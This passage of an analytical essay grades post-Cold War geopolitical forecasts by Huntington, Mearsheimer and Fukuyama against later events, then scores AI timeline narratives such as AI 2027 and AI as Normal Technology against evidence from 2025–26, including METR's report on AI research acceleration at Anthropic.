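The democratic peace has the best record, though it depends on definitions. E-International Relations' *Huntington vs. Mearsheimer vs. Fukuyama* (2018) points out that the theory holds if "democracy" means a mature democracy with a history of competitive elections, and "war" means at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought over Kargil in 1999, but defenders of the theory usually reply that Pakistan's democracy was not mature.

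Mearsheimer's forecast for Europe is hard to grade because it assumed that both superpowers would leave, but only the Soviet Union did, while about 100,000 American troops stayed. Europe still became more violent, as he predicted. The war in Bosnia alone killed about 100,000 people, more than six times his figure for deaths in all the European conflicts of 1945–90. He also expected nuclear weapons to spread and European cooperation to weaken, but Ukraine and Belarus gave up the nuclear weapons on their soil, and most members of the European Union adopted a single currency.

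Huntington's forecast does badly on the deadliest wars since 1993. Most of them, including those in Rwanda, Congo, Syria, Tigray and Sudan, were fought between people of the same civilisation. His forecast looks better when judged from 2010, because of the attacks of September 2001 and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Kaplan's forecasts looked best around 2015, which is not one of the three dates. In 2014 Islamic State bulldozed the border between Iraq and Syria, and Kurdish fighters became America's main partners on the ground against it. A reviewer in 2015 might have rated his forecasts about borders and the Kurds well. Since the war in Gaza began in October 2023, hardly anyone would call the Kurdish conflict more central than the Israeli-Palestinian one.

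### Balancing, multipolarity and conflict

Fettweis (2004), in *Evaluating IR's Crystal Balls*, compared how well schools of thought, instead of individual writers, had predicted events in the fourteen years after the Berlin Wall fell, using a set of articles that scholars wrote soon after its fall. Neorealists, who hold a modern form of realism, expected other states after the Cold War to arm or ally against the United States (balancing), several great powers of similar strength to emerge (multipolarity), and conflict to increase. Constructivists, who stress the ideas and norms that states share, disagreed on all three points, and their predictions were more accurate on each.

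That was a fair verdict in 2004. No alliance had formed against the United States, even after it invaded Iraq. The realist Christopher Layne had predicted in 1993 that multipolarity would arrive between 2000 and 2010, but there was little sign of it.

But Fettweis was writing near the height of American dominance, and official opinion soon changed (Edelman 2010). In 2004 the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range forecasts for the American government, expected American dominance to last. Four years later it forecast that the world would be multipolar by 2025. Since then China has built the world's largest navy by number of ships, and in 2022 it declared a partnership with "no limits" with Russia. Neorealists would score better on balancing today than in 2004. They would probably score better on conflict too, since the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts wars, found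 more armed conflicts involving states in 2024 than in any year since 1946.

Whether the world has become multipolar is still disputed. *Unipolarity is not over yet* (2024) measures polarity by advanced military capabilities and finds that the United States is still by far the most powerful state. On this measure, a second superpower is possible but a multipolar world is unlikely, so the National Intelligence Council was wrong to forecast multipolarity by 2025. Measuring economic output instead could lead to a different conclusion.

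The constructivists also had an easier task. Their central idea is that rivalry between states depends on what the states believe about each other, which is compatible with both peace and war. The scholars Fettweis checked made definite predictions and deserve credit for them. It is less clear that their theory deserves credit, because a constructivist in 1990 could also have used it to predict new rivalries.

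### Statistical tests of Huntington

Political scientists could test Huntington's thesis statistically, because they already had data on conflicts between states and could sort the states into his civilisations.

Russett, Oneal and Cox (2000), in *Clash of Civilizations, or Realism and Liberalism Déjà Vu?*, studied militarised disputes between pairs of states from 1950 to 1992. In these disputes a state threatens or uses force, though most stop well short of war. After accounting for the influences that realists stress (shared borders, alliances and relative power) and those that liberals stress (whether both states are democracies, and how much they trade), they found that two states from different civilisations were no more likely to clash than two from the same one. Disputes between the West and Islam were no more common than disputes between or within most other groups. Conflict was significantly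 rarer only within the West. Disputes across civilisational lines also became less common as the Cold War wound down, when Huntington expected them to increase.

Henderson and Tucker (2001), in *Clear and Present Strangers*, counted only wars between states, but went back to 1816 and split the record into three periods:

- From 1816 to 1945, states of the same civilisation were more likely to fight each other than states of different ones.
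- From 1946 to 1988, civilisation made no significant difference, which fits Huntington's view that the Cold War suppressed such conflicts.
- From 1989 to 1992, it still made no significant difference.

Giacomo Chiozza (2002) extended the record to 1997 and again found that pairs of states from different civilisations were no more prone to conflict.

In *Try Again*, his reply to Russett and colleagues, Huntington (2000) objected that his thesis was about the world after the Cold War, while the Cold War made up well over 90% of the years they had studied. He was right about the proportion. The objection also has some force against Henderson and Tucker, whose last period covers four years, too few to show much of a pattern because states rarely go to war. Chiozza had about twice as many years after the Cold War, which is better but still short.

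However, Huntington himself used older history as evidence. In the 1993 article, he wrote that differences between civilisations had, over the centuries, produced the longest and most violent conflicts, and he traced the struggle between Islam and the West back 1,300 years. Henderson and Tucker's result for 1816 to 1945 therefore counts against his thesis.

A bigger gap in the tests is that they cover only conflicts between states. Al-Qaeda is not a state, and many of Huntington's examples were fights between neighbouring groups inside one country. By his own count, slightly fewer than half of the 48 ethnic conflicts under way in early 1993 were between groups from different civilisations. That number means little without knowing how many neighbouring groups differ in civilisation. Nearly half is a lot if only a fifth of them do, but if half of them do, civilisation makes no difference. For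 wars between states, the share of pairs of opposing countries that come from different civilisations also rises substantially if one counts every country that joined a war and includes the years after the 1990s, because dozens of Western countries sent troops to Afghanistan and Iraq.

The evidence against Huntington is therefore strong for ordinary disputes between states and weaker for terrorism and civil war.

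### Fukuyama and the retreat of democracy

Democracy has been declining for about two decades. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden scores every country with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74% of the world's people now live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Only 7% live in liberal democracies, which combine free elections with courts and legislatures that can check the government, down from 17%. V-Dem no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy.

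Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives a similar picture. The share of people who live in countries it rates Free fell from 46% to 21% in twenty years, even though the number of Free countries rose from 87 to 88. Most of the drop came when Freedom House downgraded India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, to Partly Free in 2021. Of the 87 countries that were Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free throughout.

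The date the decline began also depends on the measure. In V-Dem's data, democracy peaked in 2012 if every country counts equally, in 2003 if countries are weighted by population, and in 2000 if they are weighted by the size of their economies. A reviewer in 2010 could therefore have reported either that democracy was still spreading or that it had been retreating for ten years.

Fukuyama defends his thesis by saying he made a claim about ideals, not events. He repeated this in November 2026, in two interviews with the journalist Shikha Dalmia, *End of History Doesn't Mean Civil Rights Gains Can't Be Lost* and *Liberal Democracy Will Revive Because There Is No Better Alternative*. It matches his 1989 article, in which he expected many countries to stay undemocratic for a long time. He can also reasonably argue that no rival has replaced communism. The two candidates he considered in 1989,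 political Islam and nationalism, still lack worldwide appeal. China comes closest to offering an alternative. Xi Jinping told a party congress in 2017 that China's path was a new option for other countries, but the Chinese government hasn't asked them to become communist.

But Fukuyama also argued in 1989 that ideas shape events in the long run. If so, a long enough retreat of democracy should count as evidence that liberal democracy is losing its appeal as an ideal, and he has never said how long would be enough. Byrnes (2026) argues in *Francis Fukuyama's Failures of Imagination*, a review of Fukuyama's new memoir, that Fukuyama can see the flaws in liberal democracy but can't take seriously the kind of politics that might fix them. If Byrnes is right, Fukuyama's claim that there is no better alternative may partly reflect which alternatives he is willing to consider.

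His prediction about war, which did not concern ideals, failed in 2022 when Russia invaded Ukraine. Ukraine was arguably a large state, with about 40 million people and more territory than any other country wholly in Europe.

### Russia and Ukraine

In the summer of 1993 *Foreign Affairs* printed Huntington's article and one by Mearsheimer back to back. Both men discussed the quarrels between Russia and Ukraine over Crimea, the Black Sea fleet and nuclear weapons, and they reached opposite conclusions.

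Huntington thought that the likelihood of violence "should be low" between two peoples with so much shared culture. Mearsheimer (1993), in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, thought the situation "ripe for the outbreak of security competition". He gave four reasons:

1. Great powers with a long, unprotected common border often become rivals out of fear.
2. Russians and Ukrainians had a grim shared history that could feed an aggressive nationalism.
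3. They already had several disputes, and some Russian officials were calling Ukraine's independence "transitional".
4. About 11.5 million Russians lived in Ukraine, and mistreating them could set off a crisis.

This is an unusually fair test because Huntington accepted it. In his 1996 book, he quoted Mearsheimer's prediction, contrasted it with his own, and said a theory should be judged by whether its predictions are more accurate than its rivals'.

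Huntington's forecast that Russia and Ukraine were unlikely to fight held up for about twenty years. Ukraine agreed in January 1994 to give up its nuclear weapons, and in 1997 the two countries divided the Black Sea fleet and signed a treaty of friendship. They quarrelled over gas prices in 2006 and 2009, when Russia cut off supplies, but there was no fighting. Then Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and sent forces into eastern Ukraine. On 24 February 2022 it invaded the whole country, beginning the largest war in Europe since 1945.

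Mearsheimer was clearly right about the rivalry, but much of the rest of the article was wrong. He called a nuclear-armed Ukraine "inevitable" and said the West could do nothing to prevent it, a few months before Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons. He thought American troops were unlikely to return to Europe in large numbers if Russia turned aggressive, but the United States sent about 20,000 more in 2022. He was also sure Ukraine could not build an army able to stop a Russian attack, but Ukraine's army, with Western weapons, drove the Russians back from Kyiv.

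ThinkScotland's *Is Prof. Mearsheimer being proven right about nuclear deterrence?* (2023) argues, roughly, that Mearsheimer's nuclear forecast failed because governments ignored his advice, and that the war proves the advice was good. Russia, Britain and the United States promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, and Res Publica's *The nuclear message from Russia to the rest of the world* notes that Russia has been breaking that promise since 2014. Russia plausibly would have left a nuclear Ukraine alone. But Mearsheimer reported that Ukraine apparently could not launch the 1,656 strategic warheads on its soil. It would have had to take control of them while Russia watched, and he could only argue that Russia would probably not attack first.

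It is also unclear whether Mearsheimer's reasoning was correct. In 1993 he thought Russia and Ukraine's shared border and history made conflict likely whatever the West did, though he warned that extending NATO's protection to Ukraine would enrage Russia. In *Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault* (2014), he put most of the blame on Western policy. Keeping NATO out of Ukraine might have preserved peace if the 2014 explanation is right, but not if the border and history were enough to cause the rivalry.

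Defense Priorities' *Assessing realist and liberal explanations for the Russo Ukrainian war* defends the realists by correctly noting that they had warned about Ukraine for years, but other theories could also have produced the warning. *Plan Z*, published by the Marine Corps University, examines four questions about Russia's behavior whose answers would differ depending on whether Russia was seeking security or had other aims. On all four, the evidence is hard to reconcile with security as the main motive. Mearsheimer's second and third reasons, nationalism and Russian refusal to accept Ukraine's independence, fit that finding better than his first, but they aren't distinctively realist.

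Huntington was partly right about Ukraine. He drew the eastern edge of Western civilisation through the country, between its more Catholic west and its Orthodox east, and suggested in 1996 that it might split along that line. He expected a split to be more violent than Czechoslovakia's and far less bloody than Yugoslavia's. A 2018 article in E-International Relations described that prediction as "currently correct", when the fighting in the east had killed about 13,000 people. Within a few years the war had killed more people than all the Yugoslav wars combined. Ukraine also did not split along his line. People in Kharkiv, a mostly Russian-speaking city well to the east of it, fought Russia's invasion.

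### How the verdict depends on the date

Reviewers have favored a different writer roughly once a decade. Betts wrote in 2010 that Fukuyama's vision had seemed truest when the Berlin Wall fell and Huntington's after September 2001, and that Mearsheimer's might seem truest once China's power was fully grown. He found Huntington's message the most trenchant of the three and said Mearsheimer's forecast of NATO's collapse had "worn thinner with each passing year". After Russia took Crimea in 2014, Marginal Revolution's *John Mearsheimer on Ukraine and nuclear weapons, in 1993* (2014) called Mearsheimer's 1993 article prescient throughout. In 2018 E-International Relations found all three theses salvageable but criticized Mearsheimer's because great-power competition had still not really emerged, which few people would write today.

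In 2016 two political scientists sorted the rival forecasts differently, into two optimistic groups and two pessimistic ones. One optimistic group expected liberal ideas to keep the peace, and the other expected American dominance to do so. One pessimistic group, which included Huntington and Kaplan, expected new kinds of conflict, and the other expected a return to the balance of power. Each group explained the main security pattern of one period after the Cold War but failed to explain the other periods.

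One explanation is that each theory is right under certain conditions, which come and go. That seems partly true, since realism explains more when several strong states distrust each other. But such a theory is useful to a government only if someone can tell in advance when its conditions will hold, and none of the writers could.

The timing of the reviews also biases them. People reread old forecasts after something dramatic has happened, and they reread the one that fits. Another quiet year between Russia and Ukraine in 2005 was weak evidence against Mearsheimer, but hardly anybody treated it that way. Between the summer of 1993 and the end of 2026, the two countries spent nearly 21 years without fighting and almost 13 in conflict. In 1993, Huntington was the better guide for a minister who cared about the next two decades, but a minister deciding whether Ukraine should permanently give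 up its weapons needed Mearsheimer's forecast.

### Vague claims, missing dates and protected cores

Three separate faults make these forecasts hard to score, and each needs a different cure.

Some claims are too vague to check. "Security competition" could describe a quarrel over gas prices or an invasion, which is why Mearsheimer gets a "partly" for 2010. In 1999 Huntington called the world "uni-multipolar", a phrase that could fit almost any decade. Krauthammer cites it in *The Unipolar Moment Revisited* as a denial of American dominance. Forecasters can avoid vagueness by naming beforehand an observation that would prove them wrong. Huntington did this for Russia and Ukraine, which is why people can say so confidently that he was mistaken on that point.

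Some forecasts were clear but hard to test because they had no date or a distant one. Mearsheimer didn't say when the rivalry would begin, so any violent year could vindicate him, but peaceful years before 2014 couldn't refute him. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, conceded in 2000 that his theory could predict that a balance of power would return but not when. Kaplan's forecast covered the 50 years to 2044, so it can't be fully judged yet. Layne and the National Intelligence Council did give dates, and their forecasts look worse in hindsight mainly because they could be proved wrong. Dates don't help much if the claim is vague, however. The Council's deadline of 2025 has passed, and scholars still disagree about whether the world is multipolar.

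A theory is hardest to correct when its supporters protect its core idea by adding exceptions. *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs* (Vasquez, 1997) examined how realists had dealt with evidence that states often don't balance against the strongest power. It applied the philosopher Imre Lakatos's rule that scientists may repair a failed theory only if the new version also predicts something new that turns out to be true. The realists' repairs mostly explained the failure and predicted nothing further. Some realists came to argue that war is likely when one side is much stronger, and others that it is likely when the sides are about equal. Vasquez compared this to the bet "Heads, I win; tails, you lose," because one of the two claims will fit almost any war.

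In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, Legro and Moravcsik (1999) made the related complaint that many recent realists had explained cases that didn't fit the theory by appealing to beliefs, domestic politics and international institutions, which earlier realists had played down. This left realism with little more than the assumptions that there is no world government and that states act rationally, which most rival theories also accept. Unlike Vasquez, they thought realism could recover if its supporters returned to a narrower set of assumptions about conflict and material power.

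Defenders of the democratic peace limit it to mature democracies because countries appear to be at greater risk of war while becoming democratic, a claim that can be tested. The limit could still become an excuse for dismissing counterexamples. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally. A war between the two countries would look like the clearest counterexample the theory has faced. But V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, while Freedom House still rates it Free, so a defender could dismiss the war by choosing V-Dem's index. The only way to prevent this is to choose the index before such a war happens.

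## How have the AI narratives fared against the evidence?

At the end of 2025, AI progress seemed to be behind the takeoff narrative's schedule, and the narrative's best-known forecasters had moved their predicted dates several years later. By November 2026 they had moved the dates earlier, mainly because of one report on one company. Over the same period, most businesses adopted AI about as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, and freely downloadable models stayed much closer to the leading models than Aschenbrenner had forecast.

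### How AI 2027 scored

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than anything Huntington or Mearsheimer wrote, because much of it consists of dated numerical predictions. In February 2026, two of its writers graded the part that covers 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They gave each number a multiplier, where 1 means reality was moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means it was moving half as fast. OpenAI's valuation shows roughly how this works. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI got there in October, after about six months, so reality moved at about a third of the predicted speed.

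Some predictions did much better than that. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. Others did worse. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, was forecast to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. Averaged by category, the multipliers came to between 58% and 66%, and Lifland and Kokotajlo settled on "roughly 65%". They judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace, such as the prediction that AI assistants would be able to book a trip but few people would use them.

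The figure depends on some debatable choices. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though the two thought this was a worse measure. The choice of curve matters even more for METR's tests of how long a coding task AI can complete. Progress on those tests was about on schedule compared with a typical run of the group's April 2025 model (1.04 times the pace), but about a third slower (0.66 times the pace) than the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

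With more data, the two raised their estimate to about 75% that July. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. That is a good score for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction when it came out.

### Later, then earlier

The group's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are easy to misread, because they refer to different milestones:

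- An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is close to what the two camps' joint statement calls strong AGI.

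Superintelligence would come after all of these. The table gives two group members' median forecasts, the dates by which each thought a milestone was as likely as not to have arrived.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
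| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

In 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates, partly because of events and partly because it improved its model. In 2026, it moved them earlier because coding agents had improved faster than it had expected. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the reasons, including a judgment call by Kokotajlo. He had assumed that AI would need to handle tasks that take a person three years before it could replace a company's coders. After seeing what Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could do, he cut that to one year.

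By August the group had a method that avoids this guess. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers now and estimates how long the speed-up will take to reach the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2x and the target at 20x, and assumed that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees imply a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027.

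The starting value is the weak point. A METR experiment found a speed-up of only 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was an underestimate because the developers who expected AI to help most were less willing to take part and work without it. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 4x.

### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate that changed the group's forecasts more than anything else that year. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people, and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They tracked Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since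 October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall estimate was that progress was "around twice" as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

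Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, pointed out that a speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Lifland's median date for AI replacing coders, an easier job, had been January 2030.

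The group reached 2027 in several ways. Extrapolating the recent pace gives July or September 2027, a method based on the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and one based on staff reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. These methods agree fairly well, but nearly all use data about Anthropic, and several rely on its employees' opinions, so misleading data would make them wrong together. The group also published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

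### How far to trust it

Anthropic could remove anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators state that the company cut a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. When a House of Commons committee asked about the cuts, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British office, refused to hand over the full version and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

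The publicly checkable evidence is less dramatic. METR's figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, and other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) concedes that public models alone could be read as showing one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but credited it to reasoning models, a new kind of product, rather than to AI doing research.

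The claim that AI causes most of the acceleration is the one that matters for a takeoff, and readers have to take it largely on METR's word. They have some reason to trust METR, which took no payment from Anthropic and whose team, Mowshowitz notes, had not expected a large acceleration. However, METR admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises the cuts. One team member also received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and a colleague checked that person's work. None of this suggests that METR is wrong, but the 80% is an expert judgement that nobody outside can repeat.

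Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a rough check. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and saw only the public version. The argument starts from the fact that progress comes from more computing power as well as from better algorithms, and AI mostly speeds up the algorithms:

1. Suppose each contributed half of the earlier progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate and the total doubles, algorithms must improve three times as fast, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1.
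2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' time and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress varies with the square root of each, so tripling it through researchers' work alone takes nine times as much work.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further.

Cotra estimates a speed-up of about 10x, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12x. But staff reports have a poor record. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compared the 4x that staff had reported for Mythos with an outside researcher's estimate of 1.6x, and found the lower figure more believable. If Todd and Cotra are both right, the real speed-up must have grown about sixfold within the year.

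METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life". So METR's report is good evidence that research at one company has become much faster with AI, but weaker evidence about when AI will do that research alone, which is the milestone the takeoff narrative depends on.

### Can AI out-forecast people?

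Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't clearly beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly people who work in teams with simple software to help them. People can now test this prediction. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they think good teams already get close to the limit of what anyone could know in advance, so extra computation won't keep improving forecasts the way it keeps improving chess play.

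Metaculus runs a regular match between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

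AI did better in a different contest, which was open to anyone. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September, which no AI had won before. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had already found in July that AI was probably level with skilled human forecasters on the institute's own test. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but has since changed his mind. In Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a start-up founder says that his system turned $35 into $2 million on a betting market. Alexander believed him, but founders whose systems lost money had less reason to report their results.

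Strictly, the prediction has held, though narrowly, because the AI has matched a team of experts but not outperformed it. The next few seasons should be a better test. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit, the AI team's score should stop rising near zero. If it rises well above zero, the limit applied only to people. Their prediction leaves some room, though, because they expect people to get better by using AI, and a professional with a strong AI assistant could keep level with the same AI for a long time.

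### How fast businesses take AI up

The diffusion narrative has matched the evidence on uptake well. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI and that the share is rising gradually. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before, although the models had improved enormously. This fits what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Profit slightly understates the gains from AI, because competition can pass them to customers.

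The exceptions are concentrated where adoption is easiest. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning at a rate of $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. In a survey analysed by the research group Epoch AI, 421 forecasters, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030, predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025. The three companies reached $30.4 billion. Even enthusiasts underestimated how quickly customers would start paying, which is a problem for a theory built on slow uptake.

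However, slow uptake in general is weak evidence against a takeoff. In the joint statement of November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will behave like a normal technology until something like strong AGI exists. They too expected hospitals and insurers to adopt AI slowly. The Census Bureau and McKinsey figures are therefore good evidence that the diffusion narrative describes the present correctly, but they can't show whether it will still be right in 2028.

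### Situational Awareness after two years

Readers published two scorecards of Aschenbrenner's essay around its second anniversary, both with substantial help from Claude. The table follows their findings up to mid-2026.

| Aschenbrenner's forecast (2024) | Position by mid-2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI outdoes college graduates at much knowledge work by 2025–26 | Largely true on tests of such work | On track |
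| Investment in computing climbs towards a trillion dollars | Faster than he projected | Ahead |
| AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | About $60 billion on the most generous count that spring | Behind |
| Open models fade as laboratories keep their methods secret | Open Chinese models three to six months behind, and much cheaper | Wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Not yet | Open |
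| The American government starts its own AGI project by 2027–28 | No such project | Open |

He was right about most of the trends in technology and money, and METR's later report makes his 2027 date look better than it did in the summer. His mistake about open models matters more than its single row in the table suggests, because his plan relied on secrecy to keep America ahead for years. If anyone can download a model nearly as good a few months later, secrecy protects that lead for only a few months. China's progress may owe a lot to copying American models' outputs, but that does little to defend the forecast, since the lead was never secure if rivals could copy it through a public product.

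A defender could say that Aschenbrenner only needed the best models to stay secret, and they have. Companies now use their strongest systems internally and haven't released them, so comparing public models understates the gap with China. That reply is fair, but it would be stronger if the gap had been widening, and people outside the companies have little way of knowing whether it has. There is still little evidence for the essay's central premise, that the Chinese state would race for AGI.

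### What the two camps expected by 2029

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk, contains the forecast that has held up worst. Both camps agreed that by early 2029 strong AGI would probably not have arrived, people would still do most jobs, and AI systems would "not be able to independently discover new science". Kokotajlo's side agreed only barely, because their own scenario had strong AGI arriving in 2027, which they still thought possible.

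Eleven months later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The same day it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard puzzles. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction (quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). In November, AI was used in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the best-known open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

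Whether this counts as discovering new science "independently" depends on which part of the work the AI must do itself. People chose the questions, and OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 known problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Without human guidance, the model then did the part mathematicians find hardest. In another case, however, an internal Anthropic model found a proof that overturned two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, and the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

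If "independently" means without help in finding the answer, the forecast failed more than two years early. If it also means choosing the question and deciding which results matter, the forecast may still hold. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because it doesn't require experiments, as biology does, and a computer can check the proofs in about 45% of OpenAI's papers. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that the need for experiments is the kind of outside limit they had in mind. But they had also written that there are few real tasks where AI can far outperform people as it does in chess, and proving theorems now looks like one of them.

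Kokotajlo's side has in effect abandoned another part of the statement. In November 2025, all five signatories, from both sides, expected strong AGI to arrive no earlier than 2029. A year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance of strong AGI, or something very close to it, arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

### Why the tests settle so little

The two camps' predictions about the next few years mostly overlap. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown think tank, hosted a two-day workshop where people from both camps tried to find strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, could not. Similarly, in Epoch's survey, forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later, so their good forecasts for that year gave no reason to prefer either group's view of the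 2030s.

AI capabilities and their effects on society also change at different speeds. The same 421 forecasters were nearly right about several benchmarks, but they predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about 0.6%. People who judge the narratives by benchmarks will favour takeoff, and those who judge them by profits or polls will favour diffusion, even if neither group has made a mistake.

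Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario. They deserve some credit for publishing the spreadsheet and preferring the lower average, and they have moved their dates in both directions, which people defending a fixed story tend not to do. But nobody can judge neutrally which of their own curves was the real prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor made fewer dated predictions, so there is less to grade. They complain in their guide that the two camps can't agree even about things anyone can observe today, such as how quickly people are adopting AI, and they are right that forecasts are of little use until someone measures the present better. Company secrecy makes such measurement harder, as the cuts to METR's report show.

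### Where the narratives now disagree

After the events of 2026, the narratives do make different predictions about the next two years or so. These five indicators separate them best.

| Indicator | Takeoff | Diffusion | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up research at the leading companies | Keeps climbing well past 2x during 2027 | Levels off as other limits bite | No clear prediction |
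| Share of companies whose profits AI affects | Jumps soon after AI beats top experts | Creeps up whatever the models can do | No clear prediction |
| AI against a team of professional forecasters | AI pulls clearly ahead | They stay about level | No clear prediction |
| Gap between the best secret and best open models | Widens as AI does the research | Stays at months | Widens, and the lead lasts |
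| Government control of the leading American laboratories | Depends on how officials react | Ordinary regulation | A national project by 2028 |

The forecasting match will probably give the earliest answer, because Metaculus publishes results every season and both sides can agree in advance on what counts as a win. If the AI team had a statistically significant lead two seasons in a row, that would be enough to show that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong on that point. The research speed-up matters most but is the hardest to track. METR needed eleven weeks inside one company to produce one estimate, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

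## How much weight does such a forecast deserve?

Evidence over the next few years may show which AI narrative is most accurate, but officials have to decide before then how far to trust each one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades asking experts to put probabilities on world events and comparing their answers with what happened. His results are the best available guide to how reliable confident political forecasts usually are.

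### Hedgehogs and foxes

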